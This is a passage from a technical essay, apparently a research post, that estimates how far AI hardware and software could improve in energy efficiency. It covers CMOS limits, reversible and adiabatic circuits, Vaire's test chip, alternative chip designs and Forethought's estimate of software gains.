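Manufacturers largely solved the problem of leakage current in the 2010s with the FinFET, a transistor whose gate wraps around a raised fin of silicon and shuts off the current more completely. One study found leakage of about 2 x 10^-13 amperes per transistor, which adds up to 0.01 watts for the whole chip. At the lower voltages of a future chip, leakage would use at most a tenth as much energy as switching, even if the leakage current per transistor did not fall. Ho and colleagues leave leakage out of their estimate because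 it is so small.

The omission is hard to defend at the lowest voltages. At 0.1 volts, a transistor can carry at most about 46 times as much current when on as when off, so each operation takes much longer and idle transistors leak throughout. The paper cites a study of a 16-bit multiplier that used the least energy at about 0.2 volts, because at lower voltages the extra leakage outweighed the savings. The voltage range therefore extends below the point where lowering the voltage stops helping.

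### Combining the ranges

A Monte Carlo simulation repeats a calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs. Here, each run picks a value for every input and then adds the two energies. Ranges that span the same ratio are equally likely, so a voltage between 0.1 and 0.2 is as likely as one between 0.2 and 0.4. Some inputs may rise or fall together in unknown ways, so the simulation also links them with random correlations, which widens the spread of results.

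At the middle values of the ranges, each operation uses about 0.052 femtojoules (10^-15 joules) in the transistors and 0.055 in the wires, which would allow 9.3 x 10^15 operations per joule. The simulation's central result is about half that, at 4.7 x 10^15 operations per joule, or 0.21 femtojoules per operation, because in many runs one of the two energies is far above its middle value and makes up most of the sum.

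The estimate of a 200-fold improvement has a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five in either direction, which gives a range of about 40 to 1,000. If the distribution is roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the chance that less than a twelvefold improvement remains is only about 4%. These probabilities depend on the ranges that Ho and colleagues chose, and no measurement shows that a supply of 0.15 volts is as likely to prove practical as one of 0.5 volts.

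### How precision affects energy

The H100 has no 4-bit mode, so Ho and colleagues convert their limit to 16 bits. Simple multiplication combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, which takes 16 AND gates for 4-bit numbers and 256 for 16-bit numbers. They therefore assume that energy grows with the square of the number of bits and divide by 16:

4.7 x 10^15 / 16 = 2.9 x 10^14 FP16 operations per joule

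The H100 does about 1.4 x 10^12, and the ratio is about 207.

Real chips gain less from lower precision. NVIDIA's previous generation, Blackwell, offers at most four times as many operations at FP4 as at 16 bits, a doubling each time the number of bits halves. Training the language model Llama 3.1 405B was 1.9 times as fast at FP4 as at FP8. The pattern is less regular on the newest chips. According to NVIDIA, its Rubin chip has peak rates of 4, 17.5 and 35 petaFLOP/s (10^15 operations per second) at FP16, FP8 and FP4. Halving the bits from 16 to 8 raises the rate by a factor of 4.4, but halving them again only doubles it. Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator* reports almost the same pattern for AMD's chip, with a fourfold gain followed by a twofold one. These rates partly reflect how much chip area the designers gave to each format, so they are only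 a rough guide to energy use.

Dividing the 4-bit limit by a smaller factor than the quadratic rule gives would raise the estimate. Dividing by eight would put the 16-bit limit at about 420 times the H100, and dividing by four would put it at about 830 times. But a smaller factor also suggests that real chips use much of their energy on things other than multiplying. Moving a number takes energy in proportion to its bits, not their square. The chip also has to add each product to a running total kept at higher precision, and in Nvidia's 4-bit format it has to apply a shared scale factor to each group of 16 values, neither of which the 300-transistor multiplier does. If chips continue to need energy for moving data and for these extra steps, the 4-bit limit itself is too high.

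### The gap for the chips of 2026

Chips with a 4-bit mode allow a direct comparison without the quadratic rule. In 2023, 4 bits was an optimistic choice for a general limit, but companies now train parts of large models at that precision. The calculation requires dense rates, which don't count skipped multiplications by zero. Rubin's dense rate is 35 petaFLOP/s, not the more widely quoted 50.

Power is harder to establish. NVIDIA assumes 1,800 watts per Rubin chip in its performance projections for one four-chip system. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* cites an unofficial report of 2,300 watts for Rubin and a projection of about 1,700 for the MI455X. Microsoft's *Maia 200* gives 750 watts for the company's chip, while a comparison table in heise online's *Microsoft Azure* lists an estimate of 880. NVIDIA also gives figures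 for a complete 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin chips, which works out at 2,500 watts per chip, including the power used by the rest of the site.

| Hardware | Dense FP4 operations per joule | Energy per FP4 operation | Gap to the limit at FP4 | Gap at FP16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin at 1,800 W | 1.9 x 10^13 | 51 fJ | 240 | 130 |
| Rubin at 2,300 W | 1.5 x 10^13 | 66 fJ | 310 | 170 |
| MI455X at 1,700 W | 2.4 x 10^13 | 42 fJ | 200 | 100 |
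| Maia 200 at 750 W | 1.4 x 10^13 | 74 fJ | 350 | 170 |
| 100 MW Rubin site | 1.4 x 10^13 | 71 fJ | 340 | 180 |

At its lower power rating, Rubin does about 14 times as many FP4 operations per joule as the H100 does FP16 operations. At equal precision, it does only 1.6 times as many operations per joule as the H100, or 1.2 times at its higher power rating. Most of the gain since the paper appeared has therefore come from using fewer bits. The paper's limit already assumes 4 bits, so using fewer bits brings chips no closer to it, and the gap at FP4 is still 200- to 350-fold.

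All these figures use peak rates, which real workloads don't reach, so the gap in practice is wider.

### Memory traffic

The wire lengths in the model come from the arithmetic circuits. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a real processor also fetches data from separate memory chips over much longer wires. They treat the short wires as representative because they want an upper limit on efficiency.

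The simplification matters more as arithmetic takes less energy. Rubin can read up to 22 terabytes per second from its memory, which would use 880 watts at 5 picojoules per bit, the paper's figure for present memory. Spread over 35 x 10^15 operations per second, that is 25 femtojoules per operation, about half of Rubin's total at 1,800 watts and about 120 times the model's total of 0.21 femtojoules. A chip whose arithmetic used no energy would therefore be only about twice as efficient, unless it also read from memory less often or used less energy per bit read.

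That case is unfavourable, because a chip that reuses its data doesn't need the memory's full rate. But reaching the model's limit would still require a very large saving, since fetching a 4-bit number at 5 picojoules per bit takes as much energy as 94,000 operations at the limit. The paper's estimate of wire length also hides this problem. It attributes all of the H100's power, including memory traffic, to short wires and then shrinks those wires along with the transistors, but the distance to a separate memory chip doesn't shrink in that way.

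### Why one estimate is about ten and the other about 200

Frank and Edwards expect the energy of a typical logic signal to level off at 0.2 femtojoules. Ho and colleagues allow about the same energy for an entire 4-bit operation, which involves between 30 and 3,000 switches. The estimates therefore differ in more than their units, even though Ho and colleagues consulted Frank, among others.

Part of the difference comes from counting operations instead of switches. If a tenth of the H100's transistors switch in each cycle, the chip uses about 14,800 switches per FP16 operation. The middle of the paper's range, scaled to 16 bits, is 4,800. Using fewer switches accounts for a factor of about three in the 207-fold improvement, and an estimate of energy per switch cannot include that saving. The remaining factor of about 70 comes from using less energy for each switch and its wire.

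The model's wire term shows where that factor comes from. An attojoule (aJ) is a thousandth of a femtojoule.

| | H100, as modelled | Roadmap for 2037 | Middle of the paper's ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply voltage | 1 V | 0.6 V | 0.245 V |
| Wire per switch | 240 nm | 190 nm | 49 nm |
| Capacitance per metre | 2 x 10^-10 F | 2 x 10^-10 F | 0.63 x 10^-10 F |
| Wire energy per switch | 48 aJ | 14 aJ | 0.18 aJ |

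With the roadmap's values and 4,800 switches, the wires would use about 66 femtojoules per FP16 operation, compared with about 710 in total for the H100. That is about an elevenfold improvement, even with the threefold saving in switches. Ho and colleagues' model therefore comes close to the engineers' tenfold figure if wires and voltages improve only as much as the industry expects.

The rest of the 200-fold improvement depends on going beyond the roadmap. Lowering the supply voltage from 0.6 to 0.245 volts cuts wire energy sixfold. Frank and Edwards assume the same voltage, which is prone to noise, at the upper end of their range of 2- to 12-fold gains in switching energy. A 12-fold gain and a threefold reduction in switches would together give an improvement of about 36-fold. Reaching 207-fold takes another factor of about six, which has to come from shorter wires with less capacitance.

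That last factor is the least certain. An average of 49 nanometres of wire per switch implies gates about 10 nanometres apart, about a quarter of the spacing the roadmap expects in 2037. Frank and Edwards instead assume that the 30- to 40-fold overhead for wiring and the rest of the circuit will persist. Sandia National Laboratories (2024) reached a similar result. It multiplied a minimum of about 40 kT per gate by an overhead of 500 to get a practical limit of about 80 attojoules per signal. Three such signals would exceed the 0.21 femtojoules that Ho and colleagues allow for a 4-bit operation.

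Sandia National Laboratories allowed for switching energy to fall at most 50-fold, even with very low voltages. Combined with the threefold saving in switches, that would be a 150-fold improvement, fairly close to the 207-fold one. But circuits are slow at such voltages, and neither the 50-fold limit nor the 200-fold one sets a minimum speed. A buyer would need many more chips to do the same work, which is unattractive while the chips cost more than their electricity.

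The elevenfold figure is the better guide to what manufacturers can expect by 2037, because it is based on voltages and dimensions they already plan to use. The 200-fold figure is closer to a physical ceiling for arithmetic in CMOS. Designers could approach it only by both packing transistors much more densely than the roadmap specifies and reducing memory traffic.

### The supposed floor of 100 femtojoules

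*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026), a survey of brain-inspired chips, cites Ho and colleagues for a much less optimistic claim, that CMOS needs at least about 100 femtojoules per operation. It also cites an earlier study for this number but doesn't specify the precision of the operations. The survey concludes that further progress will require new devices and materials.

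The 2023 paper doesn't support 100 femtojoules as a limit. Its central estimate is 0.21 femtojoules at 4 bits and 3.4 at 16 bits, so 100 is about 470 times too high at 4 bits and 29 times too high at 16. The closest the central estimate comes to 100 is 54 femtojoules, which the quadratic rule gives at 64 bits. The paper does list about 150 femtojoules for an FP16 operation, but that is the typical energy use in existing processors. The survey's figure may be current energy use mistaken for a minimum, or it may come from the survey's other source.

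Existing chips already use less energy than this supposed floor. Rubin, the MI455X and the Maia 200 use 42 to 74 femtojoules per FP4 operation, even if all of each chip's rated power is attributed to arithmetic. Katti and colleagues themselves list Intel's Loihi 2, a digital CMOS chip, at 15 trillion operations per joule, or 67 femtojoules per operation. At FP8, Rubin uses about 103 femtojoules per operation at its lower power rating, so the supposed floor is close to what 8-bit arithmetic uses today.

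## The view that different hardware could be a million times more efficient, or better

Chips that throw away their signal energy at every switch can't approach the Landauer bound, the minimum heat for erasing a bit. The highest estimates for hardware efficiency therefore assume machines that keep most of that energy or avoid erasing bits. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, estimates that hardware near the bound could be about three million times as efficient as today's chips. Physics permits this, but the most advanced silicon prototype has saved about 30% of the energy.

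### Forethought's estimate

The calculation in Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, starts from the Landauer bound, which allows 3 x 10^20 bit erasures per joule. An operation on 8-bit numbers takes in two of them, or 16 bits, and puts out one, so about 8 bits disappear. Forethought adds a little for intermediate results and rounds the total to 10:

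3 x 10^20 / 10 = 3 x 10^19 FLOP per joule

It puts present chips at about 10^13 FLOP per joule, which leaves room for a three-million-fold improvement, or 6.5 orders of magnitude. Nvidia's Rubin reaches almost exactly 10^13 FLOP per joule at FP8, so the figure still holds for 2026.

The number of erasures is less certain. D'Ambrosia, Daniels and colleagues (2026), in *The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression*, give the minimum energy of an irreversible calculation as

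E = kT ln 2 x (H_in - H_out)

where H_in and H_out are the entropies of the inputs and outputs in bits, or how much information they carry on average. Two 8-bit numbers carry 16 bits only if every pattern is equally likely. In the weights of neural networks (the numbers that training adjusts), the exponent bits, which set a number's scale, carry little information. An AI chip also keeps its weights in memory after using them, so it need not lose those bits at all. An ideal circuit might therefore erase fewer than 10 bits per operation.

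An ordinary circuit erases far more, because it also overwrites its intermediate results. The 4-bit multiplier that Ho and colleagues used has 16 AND gates and 12 small adders. The same layout for 8-bit whole numbers has 64 AND gates and 56 adders. Of these adders, 48 sum three bits and need about five gates each, and eight sum two bits and need two gates each. The next multiplication overwrites the outputs of all these gates, about 320 bits in total. The same 16 input bits determine all 320, but this doesn't reduce the erasure, because each gate overwrites its output without using the inputs that could have undone it. The multiplier can therefore erase up to about 320 bits per operation.

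Ordinary circuits also lose all of the signal energy, which must be about 63 kT to limit a large chip to one error a year. The table shows how much each correction reduces Forethought's estimate.

| Assumptions | Bits erased per operation | Energy lost per bit | FLOP per joule | Gap to present chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought's | 10 | 0.69 kT | 3 x 10^19 | 3,000,000 |
| Ordinary multiplier, ideal erasure | 320 | 0.69 kT | 1.1 x 10^18 | 110,000 |
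| Ten erasures, signal energy discarded | 10 | 63 kT | 3.8 x 10^17 | 38,000 |
| Ordinary multiplier, signal energy discarded | 320 | 63 kT | 1.2 x 10^16 | 1,200 |

With both corrections, the factor of three million falls to 1,200. That is still about ten times the CMOS limit of Ho and colleagues, scaled to 8 bits, partly because the 1,200 estimate leaves out the wires.

Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues make less optimistic assumptions in *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026). They put the reliability floor at about 100 kT per switching event and say that one digital multiplication and addition together take thousands of switching events. At 3,000 events, the two operations would need about 1.2 femtojoules in total, only about 170 times less energy per operation than Rubin uses at FP8. They add that neural networks tolerate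 some errors, so they could run below the floor.

A circuit can avoid the reliability margin by recovering its signal energy, but it can avoid the 320 erasures only if it can clear its intermediate results without erasing them.

### Computing without erasing

In 1973, Charles Bennett of IBM showed how a computer could work without erasing anything and still not fill its memory with leftover intermediate results. Simply storing those results would only postpone the heat from erasing them, because the machine would eventually run out of memory. Bennett's machine first computes the answer, keeping every intermediate result, and then copies the answer into blank memory. It then runs the computation backwards, which returns the intermediate results to blanks and leaves the copy in place. Frank (2021), in *Reversible Computing*, credits Bennett with showing that the idea of computing without erasure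 was coherent.

The machine must be able to undo each step. ACM Ubiquity's *Is Computing in Reverse the Next Big Thing?* explains that this requires as many outputs as inputs and a one-to-one match between them. An AND gate meets neither requirement. A reversible version, the Toffoli gate, keeps both inputs and flips a third bit if both are 1. If the third bit started at 0, it now holds the AND of the inputs. Applying the gate again restores the third bit.

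Suppose a machine has to find out whether three bits a, b and c are all 1. It has two scratch bits and an answer bit, all set to 0. If a, b and c are in fact all 1, the computation runs like this:

| Step | Scratch 1 | Scratch 2 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flip scratch 1 if a and b are 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Flip scratch 2 if scratch 1 and c are 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Flip the answer if scratch 2 is 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
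| Repeat the second flip | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Repeat the first flip | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The scratch bits end at 0 whatever the inputs were, so the machine can use them again. An ordinary circuit that kept only the answer would lose 2.46 bits on average and release at least 1.7 kT of heat. The reversible machine has no such minimum, but it takes five steps instead of two and needs the scratch bits.

The computer still holds a, b, c and the answer, and if it needs the space, erasing them must produce heat. The minimum heat therefore depends on the inputs and outputs, not on the length of the calculation. A language model that ran this way could end with only its weights, the earlier text and the new token. This is closest to the 12-bit method behind Litowitz and colleagues' figure of 5 x 10^19, although it would need hardware that can carry out some 10^12 operations and then reverse them with almost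 no energy loss.

In its simplest form, Bennett's method takes a little over twice as many steps as an ordinary computation, but the memory it needs is a bigger problem. If a model does 10^12 operations per token and saves one byte for each, it needs a terabyte of scratch space.

Bennett published a version that uses less memory in 1989. The machine computes to a halfway checkpoint, continues from there to the end, and then runs the first half backwards to clear the checkpoint. That takes three half-length runs instead of two. Each half can be divided in the same way, so a computation of 2^n segments takes 3^n segment runs and holds about n + 1 checkpoints at once. For 1,024 segments, it needs 11 checkpoints instead of 1,024, but it takes 59,049 segment runs, about 58 times as many as running straight through. Dividing the computation into more than two parts at each level reduces the time.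 For any ε above zero, a computation of T steps that uses memory S can be done in time proportional to T^(1+ε) and memory proportional to S log T, though the memory rises steeply as ε gets very small.

AI arithmetic may not need so much memory to undo its steps. Most of it consists of multiplying pairs of numbers and adding the products to a running total. If the machine still has both numbers, it can undo an addition by subtracting their product, so it doesn't have to save each intermediate total. This works exactly for whole numbers, but floating-point addition rounds the total and loses information at each step.

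### Adiabatic switching

Reversible logic saves no energy if the circuit still drains every wire to ground. To keep the energy, the circuit has to charge and discharge its wires gradually.

An ordinary circuit loses ½CV² each time it charges a wire of capacitance C to a voltage V. Suppose instead that the supply delivers the same charge, CV, as a steady current over a time t. The current is CV/t, and a switch with resistance R turns I²R into heat for the whole of that time:

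Loss = (CV/t)² x R x t = (RC/t) x CV²

Charging over a time t loses less energy than abrupt charging, by a factor of t/2RC. With a resistance of 10,000 ohms and a capacitance of one femtofarad, RC is 10 picoseconds, so charging over one nanosecond loses 2% as much energy as abrupt charging, and charging over ten nanoseconds loses 0.2%.

Draining the wire works in the same way. The circuit connects the wire to a supply at the same voltage, then lowers that voltage slowly. But the correct supply depends on whether the wire holds a 1 or a 0. If the circuit connects the wrong one, charge rushes through the switch and the energy becomes heat, as in ordinary CMOS. A reversible circuit can select the correct supply because it still has the inputs from which it computed the bit. This is why adiabatic circuits need reversible logic.

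Frank and Edwards list the other mistakes that a fully adiabatic design must avoid, including diodes in the charging path, switches that turn on while there is a voltage across them, and switches that turn off while current is flowing. Most practical designs tolerate some of the resulting losses and recover only part of the energy.

Slower is better only up to a point, because transistors leak current all the time. If A is the switching loss multiplied by the ramp time and P is the leakage power, the energy per step is

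E = A/t + P x t

The first term falls as t increases and the second rises. Their sum is lowest at t = √(A/P), where the two terms are equal and the total is 2√(AP). Leakage therefore accounts for half of the energy at the most efficient speed. Halving the minimum energy requires cutting leakage to a quarter, which designers could do with thicker insulation under the gate or very cold operation.

### Simulated gains

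Frank and Edwards estimated how much adiabatic switching could improve the transistors on the industry roadmap. They built a simple model of the transistors in each of six generations from 2022 to 2037. For each generation, they fixed the power per unit area, tried a range of voltages and calculated how many switching events per second that power allowed. Their summary compares circuits from the end of the roadmap at a very low power of 0.01 watts per die (a single piece of silicon).

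| Circuit | Supply voltage | Energy per switching event |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Roadmap value | 240 aJ |
| Conventional | 0.245 V | 40 aJ |
| Conventional | Its own optimum | 9.8 aJ |
| Adiabatic | Roadmap value | 0.76 aJ |
| Adiabatic | 0.245 V | 0.099 aJ |

The often-quoted gain of about 400 times compares adiabatic and conventional circuits at 0.245 volts. Comparing each at its best voltage is a fairer test of what slowing down can achieve, and gives a gain of about 100 times. However, the conventional circuit then runs at voltages where thermal noise would probably disrupt it, and even 0.245 volts may be too low. At the roadmap's voltage, the adiabatic circuit still uses about 13 times less energy than the best conventional one, and that gain doesn't depend on running transistors at noise-prone voltages.

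Frank and Edwards call the results preliminary. They left out current leaking through the gate insulation, the extra circuitry that reversible logic needs, and the supply that generates the slow ramps. Matching Nvidia's H100 would also take on the order of a hundred dies. The H100 makes about 1.5 x 10^19 switches a second if a tenth of its transistors switch in each cycle, while a die using 0.01 watts at 0.099 attojoules per event can handle about 10^17 events a second. Together the dies would use one or two watts instead of 700, but the buyer would have to pay for all of them.

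Other calculations show that the energy saved depends heavily on leakage and speed. Hanninen, Snider and Lent (2014) found about a tenfold saving with a pessimistic model of 32-nanometre transistors, and predicted up to a 10,000-fold saving with new low-leakage transistors. *Evaluation of Power-Clock Waveforms for Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic* (Pyrzowski, Łukowski and Todri-Sanial, 2026) describes circuits designed for TSMC's 16-nanometre process at speeds of several gigahertz. Single gates used up to 3.8 times less energy than ordinary CMOS, and an adder used up to 5.3 times less than an estimate for a conventional adder.

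Those numbers are smaller, but the speeds are close to those of real processors. The design is also only partly reversible. *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (2026) traces its remaining losses to the voltage at which transistors turn on, needless recharging of the output, and the complexity of the logic. A better circuit could reduce at least some of them. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) describes a design that recycles about 29/30 of its energy from one clock cycle to the next, which is a thirtyfold saving. It uses kinetic inductors, which store energy in the motion of charge carriers.

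### Vaire's test chip

Vaire Computing, the London company where Frank now works, has built the most advanced silicon prototype. The chip, Ice River, combines reversible logic with a resonator, a circuit in which energy moves back and forth between an inductor and a capacitor. The resonator supplies the slow voltage ramps and then takes the energy back. In an August 2025 test, the chip used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*.

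More detailed figures come from Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, a summary of a report in the trade publication EE Times. Vaire had the chip made in a 22-nanometre process and ran it at 500 megahertz. The energy-recovery factor was 1.77 for an array of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder. Vaire's *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing* defines this factor, R, as the energy that drives the logic divided by the energy lost in each cycle. The share recovered is therefore

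1 - 1/R

which gives 44% for the capacitors and 29% for the adder. Only the adder computes anything, and its 29% matches the saving that Science News reports.

According to Quantum Zeitgeist, the percentage compares the power lost by the resonator with the power lost by a standard driver that switches abruptly. This tests the resonator well, but it doesn't show that the chip uses less energy than an ordinary adder, which would have simpler logic and fewer wires to charge. Before the results came out, Neal Anderson of the University of Massachusetts suggested a stricter test to Kahn (2025), in *Startup working on ‘reversible computing’ chip for AI*. He said a significant step would be to beat a CMOS chip with standard circuits and conventional clocking at the same computation.

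The hardware saved less than the 50% Vaire had predicted from simulations. Hannah Earley, the company's chief technology officer, told Clarke for *Vaire tips ‘reversible computing’ circuit that recycles 50% of energy* that her team had concentrated on the resonator and deliberately kept the logic simple and unoptimised. The second chip is meant to have better logic and come closer to ordinary chips in performance, power and area.

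Results from that chip have yet to appear. Vaire's website lists press coverage up to September 2026 but no new measurements, and Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* describes the company's silicon so far as proof of concept. Vaire's long-term aim is a 4,000-fold improvement, which Fanatical Futurist's *Reversible computing breakthroughs could reduce AI energy consumption x4000 fold* (2025) puts 10 or 15 years away. A 30% saving is about what TSMC gained by moving to its 2-nanometre process. Ice River shows that the whole cycle of charging, computing and recovering energy can work on one chip, but it gives little evidence of whether the recovery factor can rise from 1.4 into the thousands.

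### Objections to reversible chips

The most familiar objection is that adiabatic circuits are slow, but using more chips can make up for the lower speed. Halving the clock speed cuts a chip's power, the energy it uses per second, to a quarter, and halves the energy per operation. Two chips at half speed therefore do the work of one at full speed for half the power, and ten chips at a tenth of the speed do it for a tenth of the power. Earley told the science website FirstPrinciples that halving the clock speed reduces energy fourfold, which is true of power but not of energy per operation.

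The standard reply, according to Quanta Magazine (2025), is that AI already divides its work among many processors and that cool, slow chips can be packed closer together. But a tenfold saving in electricity takes ten times as many chips, and chips cost more than the electricity. Extra chips also do less to shorten the wait for an answer, because a language model produces its tokens one after another.

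The supporters have a better answer in dark silicon, the transistors that a conventional chip would have to leave idle. An adiabatic chip could use these too, running all of its transistors at a fraction of their top speed and saving energy on each operation. By Frank and Edwards's figures for 2037, it could run about seven times slower before it needed much extra silicon.

Reversible circuits also take up more area. According to *RENESIS* (2026), a paper on converting ordinary circuit designs into adiabatic ones, most adiabatic designs send every signal along a pair of wires, one carrying the opposite of the other, and need a power supply with two to eight overlapping phases. Undoing intermediate results requires further gates. Vaire accepts that its chips have a lower top speed and need more area, but describes the extra area as slight. It hasn't yet built a processor that would test this.

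Losses in the resonator may be the hardest problem, because they limit the saving however good the logic is. Engineers rate resonators by a quality factor, Q, which is 2π times the energy stored divided by the energy lost per cycle. If all the stored energy drives the logic, the recovery factor is Q/2π. Ice River's recovery factor of 1.77 for the capacitor array then corresponds to a Q of about 11. Frank and his colleagues at Sandia reached a Q of about 3,000 in a simulation with a simple load, which would allow a recovery factor of nearly 500, but they said the design still needed finer simulations and a prototype. Vaire's target recovery factor of 4,000 would require a Q of about 25,000.

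An older objection dates from the mid-1990s, when circuit designers compared adiabatic circuits with conventional ones and found no advantage in CMOS. A conventional circuit can use a lower voltage when it runs more slowly, and its energy use falls with the square of the voltage. Much of the apparent benefit of adiabatic switching therefore disappeared when both circuits ran at the same reduced speed. Kahn reports that extra components and longer circuit paths can also cancel some of the savings, as they did in working reversible chips from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) later in the decade.

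The objection was stronger then, because supply voltages were still falling with each generation and chipmakers had an easier way to save energy. Frank and Edwards also set the conventional circuit to its best voltage, and still find a hundredfold advantage. That answers the older studies in principle, but not for a complete chip with its resonator and extra logic. Outside experts are cautious too. Erik DeBenedictis, who has worked with Frank before, told Science News that Vaire was "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone had been. Aatmesh Shrivastava of Northeastern University expects the technology to take a long time to become mainstream.

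### Analog, optical, superconducting and thermodynamic chips

Other designs try to save energy by using physical processes to do work that digital chips do with thousands of switches. *The physics of novel computation* (Perkowitz, 2026) surveys several such methods. Results from complete systems are much less impressive than calculations for single devices.

Analog in-memory chips store each weight as the electrical conductance of a memory cell. A voltage representing the input drives a current through the cell, and by Ohm's law that current equals the voltage times the conductance. Currents from many cells add up on a shared wire, which gives the sum of these products without fetching any weights. Mamaluy and colleagues estimate that such methods could cut energy use to between 1 and 100 femtojoules per operation, which they put at 100 to 10,000 times less than today's systems use. That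 comparison exaggerates the gap for low-precision AI, because Rubin's rated power already works out at 51 femtojoules per FP4 operation.

An analog chip that IBM described in 2023, with 35 million memory cells, sustained up to 12.4 x 10^12 operations per joule. This was far better than most digital chips of the time, but only slightly better than Rubin's peak at FP8. The main loss is in converting signals between analog and digital form. Higher precision also takes more energy, because each extra bit halves the noise the circuit can tolerate and so requires about four times the signal energy.

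Optical chips encode numbers in light and multiply them by changing its intensity or phase. Light loses little energy travelling through the chip, but the lasers, modulators and detectors use a lot, as do the circuits that convert the results back into digital numbers. In 2025 Lightmatter described a photonic processor that ran standard AI models at 65.5 x 10^12 operations per second. It used 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of light, which gives about 8 x 10^11 operations per joule. The H100 does about 1.4 x 10^12 operations per joule at a similar precision.

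Superconducting circuits have no electrical resistance, but they need extreme cold. *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics* (Amir, 2026) reports a memory bit that switches at -269 °C using an estimated five times the minimum energy physically possible at that temperature. The result is for a single device, not a computer. The physical limit is proportional to absolute temperature, so at -269 °C, or about 4 kelvin, it is some 70 times lower than at room temperature. A perfect refrigerator would cancel this benefit by raising the total energy by the same factor of 70. The bit would then use five times the room-temperature limit, which is still extremely little energy. Real refrigerators use several hundred watts to remove each watt of heat. At 300 watts, the total would be about 20 times the room-temperature limit.

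Thermodynamic chips use random thermal motion as part of the calculation instead of suppressing it. They suit problems that need random samples, such as generating images or estimating uncertainty. In 2025 researchers at the American company Normal Computing described a circuit board with eight connected electrical oscillators, which drew random samples and inverted small matrices. The method worked, but any energy advantage over digital chips was still a projection for larger devices. The electronics that set up each problem and read out the noisy voltages are likely to be the main source of energy loss, and a board with eight oscillators is too small to show how that loss would grow with size.

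## The view that most of the waste lies in software

Forethought thinks better software could add more than better chips. In its research note, it estimates the remaining gain at about 12 orders of magnitude for software and 6.5 for hardware. Forethought uses "software" to mean everything except computing power, so the term covers training data as well as algorithms.

Most of the 12 orders of magnitude of effective compute come from Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* For the gains they add, they hold the computation fixed and ask how much better the resulting model could get. A large training run in 2026 takes around 10^26 FLOP, and a perfected method would turn that into a model as good as today's methods would produce with 10^38. This doesn't mean that training could use a trillionth of the electricity. A trillionth of 10^26 FLOP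 is 10^14, which one Rubin chip could do in about six milliseconds, and nobody expects to train a leading model in that time. Davidson expects less room for cutting the computation needed for a model of fixed quality, which is the gain that would lower electricity use.

### How Forethought reaches 12

Forethought first estimates how much computation a person uses to learn. If the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP per second, 30 years of life (about 9.5 x 10^8 seconds) take roughly 10^24 FLOP. Forethought compares this with GPT-6, which did not exist in March 2025. It assumes that computation would grow as much from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it did from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which gives 10^29 FLOP. If each of GPT-6's operations is as useful as one of the brain's, a person learns with 100,000 times less computation, which accounts for the first five orders of magnitude in Forethought's estimate.

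The brain is probably not the best possible learner either. Davidson and Houlden estimate that better data and learning algorithms could add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, for a total of 9 to 15. Forethought uses the midpoint, 12.

In their own paper, Davidson and Houlden start from a different AI system, one that can do all the work of AI researchers. They assume that training it takes 10^28 FLOP, four orders of magnitude more than the computation in a human lifetime, and they allow this gap to range from two to six orders. Their total is therefore 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

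### The gains beyond the brain

Seven separate guesses make up the 4 to 10 orders. Three concern what people learn from, and four concern how they learn.

| Source of gain | Reasoning | Size of the guess |
|---|---|---|
| More training | The brain has far more connections than one life's experience can train well | Up to 5 orders |
| More relevant experience | People spend little of their lives on focused study | At least 3 to 10 times |
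| Better material | Lessons could be much better than what people now learn from | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from biology | A brain has to meet physical constraints that a computer doesn't | Up to 4 orders for these three together |
| Individual differences | Some people learn far better than others, so the typical brain is not at a limit | |
| Better communication | People can pass on what they know only through language | |
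| Fundamental improvements | Evolution searches blindly and may have missed better methods | 3 to 30 times |

The largest guess is the easiest to check, because language models have the same problem. The usual rule is to train a model on about 20 tokens for each of its parameters, or weights. For a budget of 10^24 FLOP, that means about 90 billion parameters and 1.8 trillion tokens. If a synapse counts as a parameter and a second of experience as a token, the brain has about 10^14 parameters and only 10^9 tokens. By this rule, it has about a thousand times too many parameters for its budget and about two thousand times too few tokens.

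DeepMind fitted a formula in 2022 that puts a price on this imbalance. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, the prediction error is

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

The first term is error that no model can avoid. With the brain's numbers, the second term is 0.007 and the third is 1.24, so nearly all of the avoidable error comes from too little experience. A balanced model reaches the same error with about 330 million parameters and 6.6 billion tokens. Training it takes 1.3 x 10^19 FLOP, almost five orders of magnitude less than the brain performs in a human lifetime.

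The agreement is encouraging, though the formula describes text models and may not hold for brains. AI developers already give their models plenty of text, so today's models already have this gain. Only a system that learns from scarce data as well as a brain does, and also gets abundant data, could get it again. Even then, the ability to learn from little data may help much less when data is abundant. Without this item, the upper guesses add up to nine orders of magnitude instead of 14.

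### Recalculating with the models of 2026

The figure of 10^29 now looks much too high. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic has clarified that this includes the reinforcement learning after the first stage of training.

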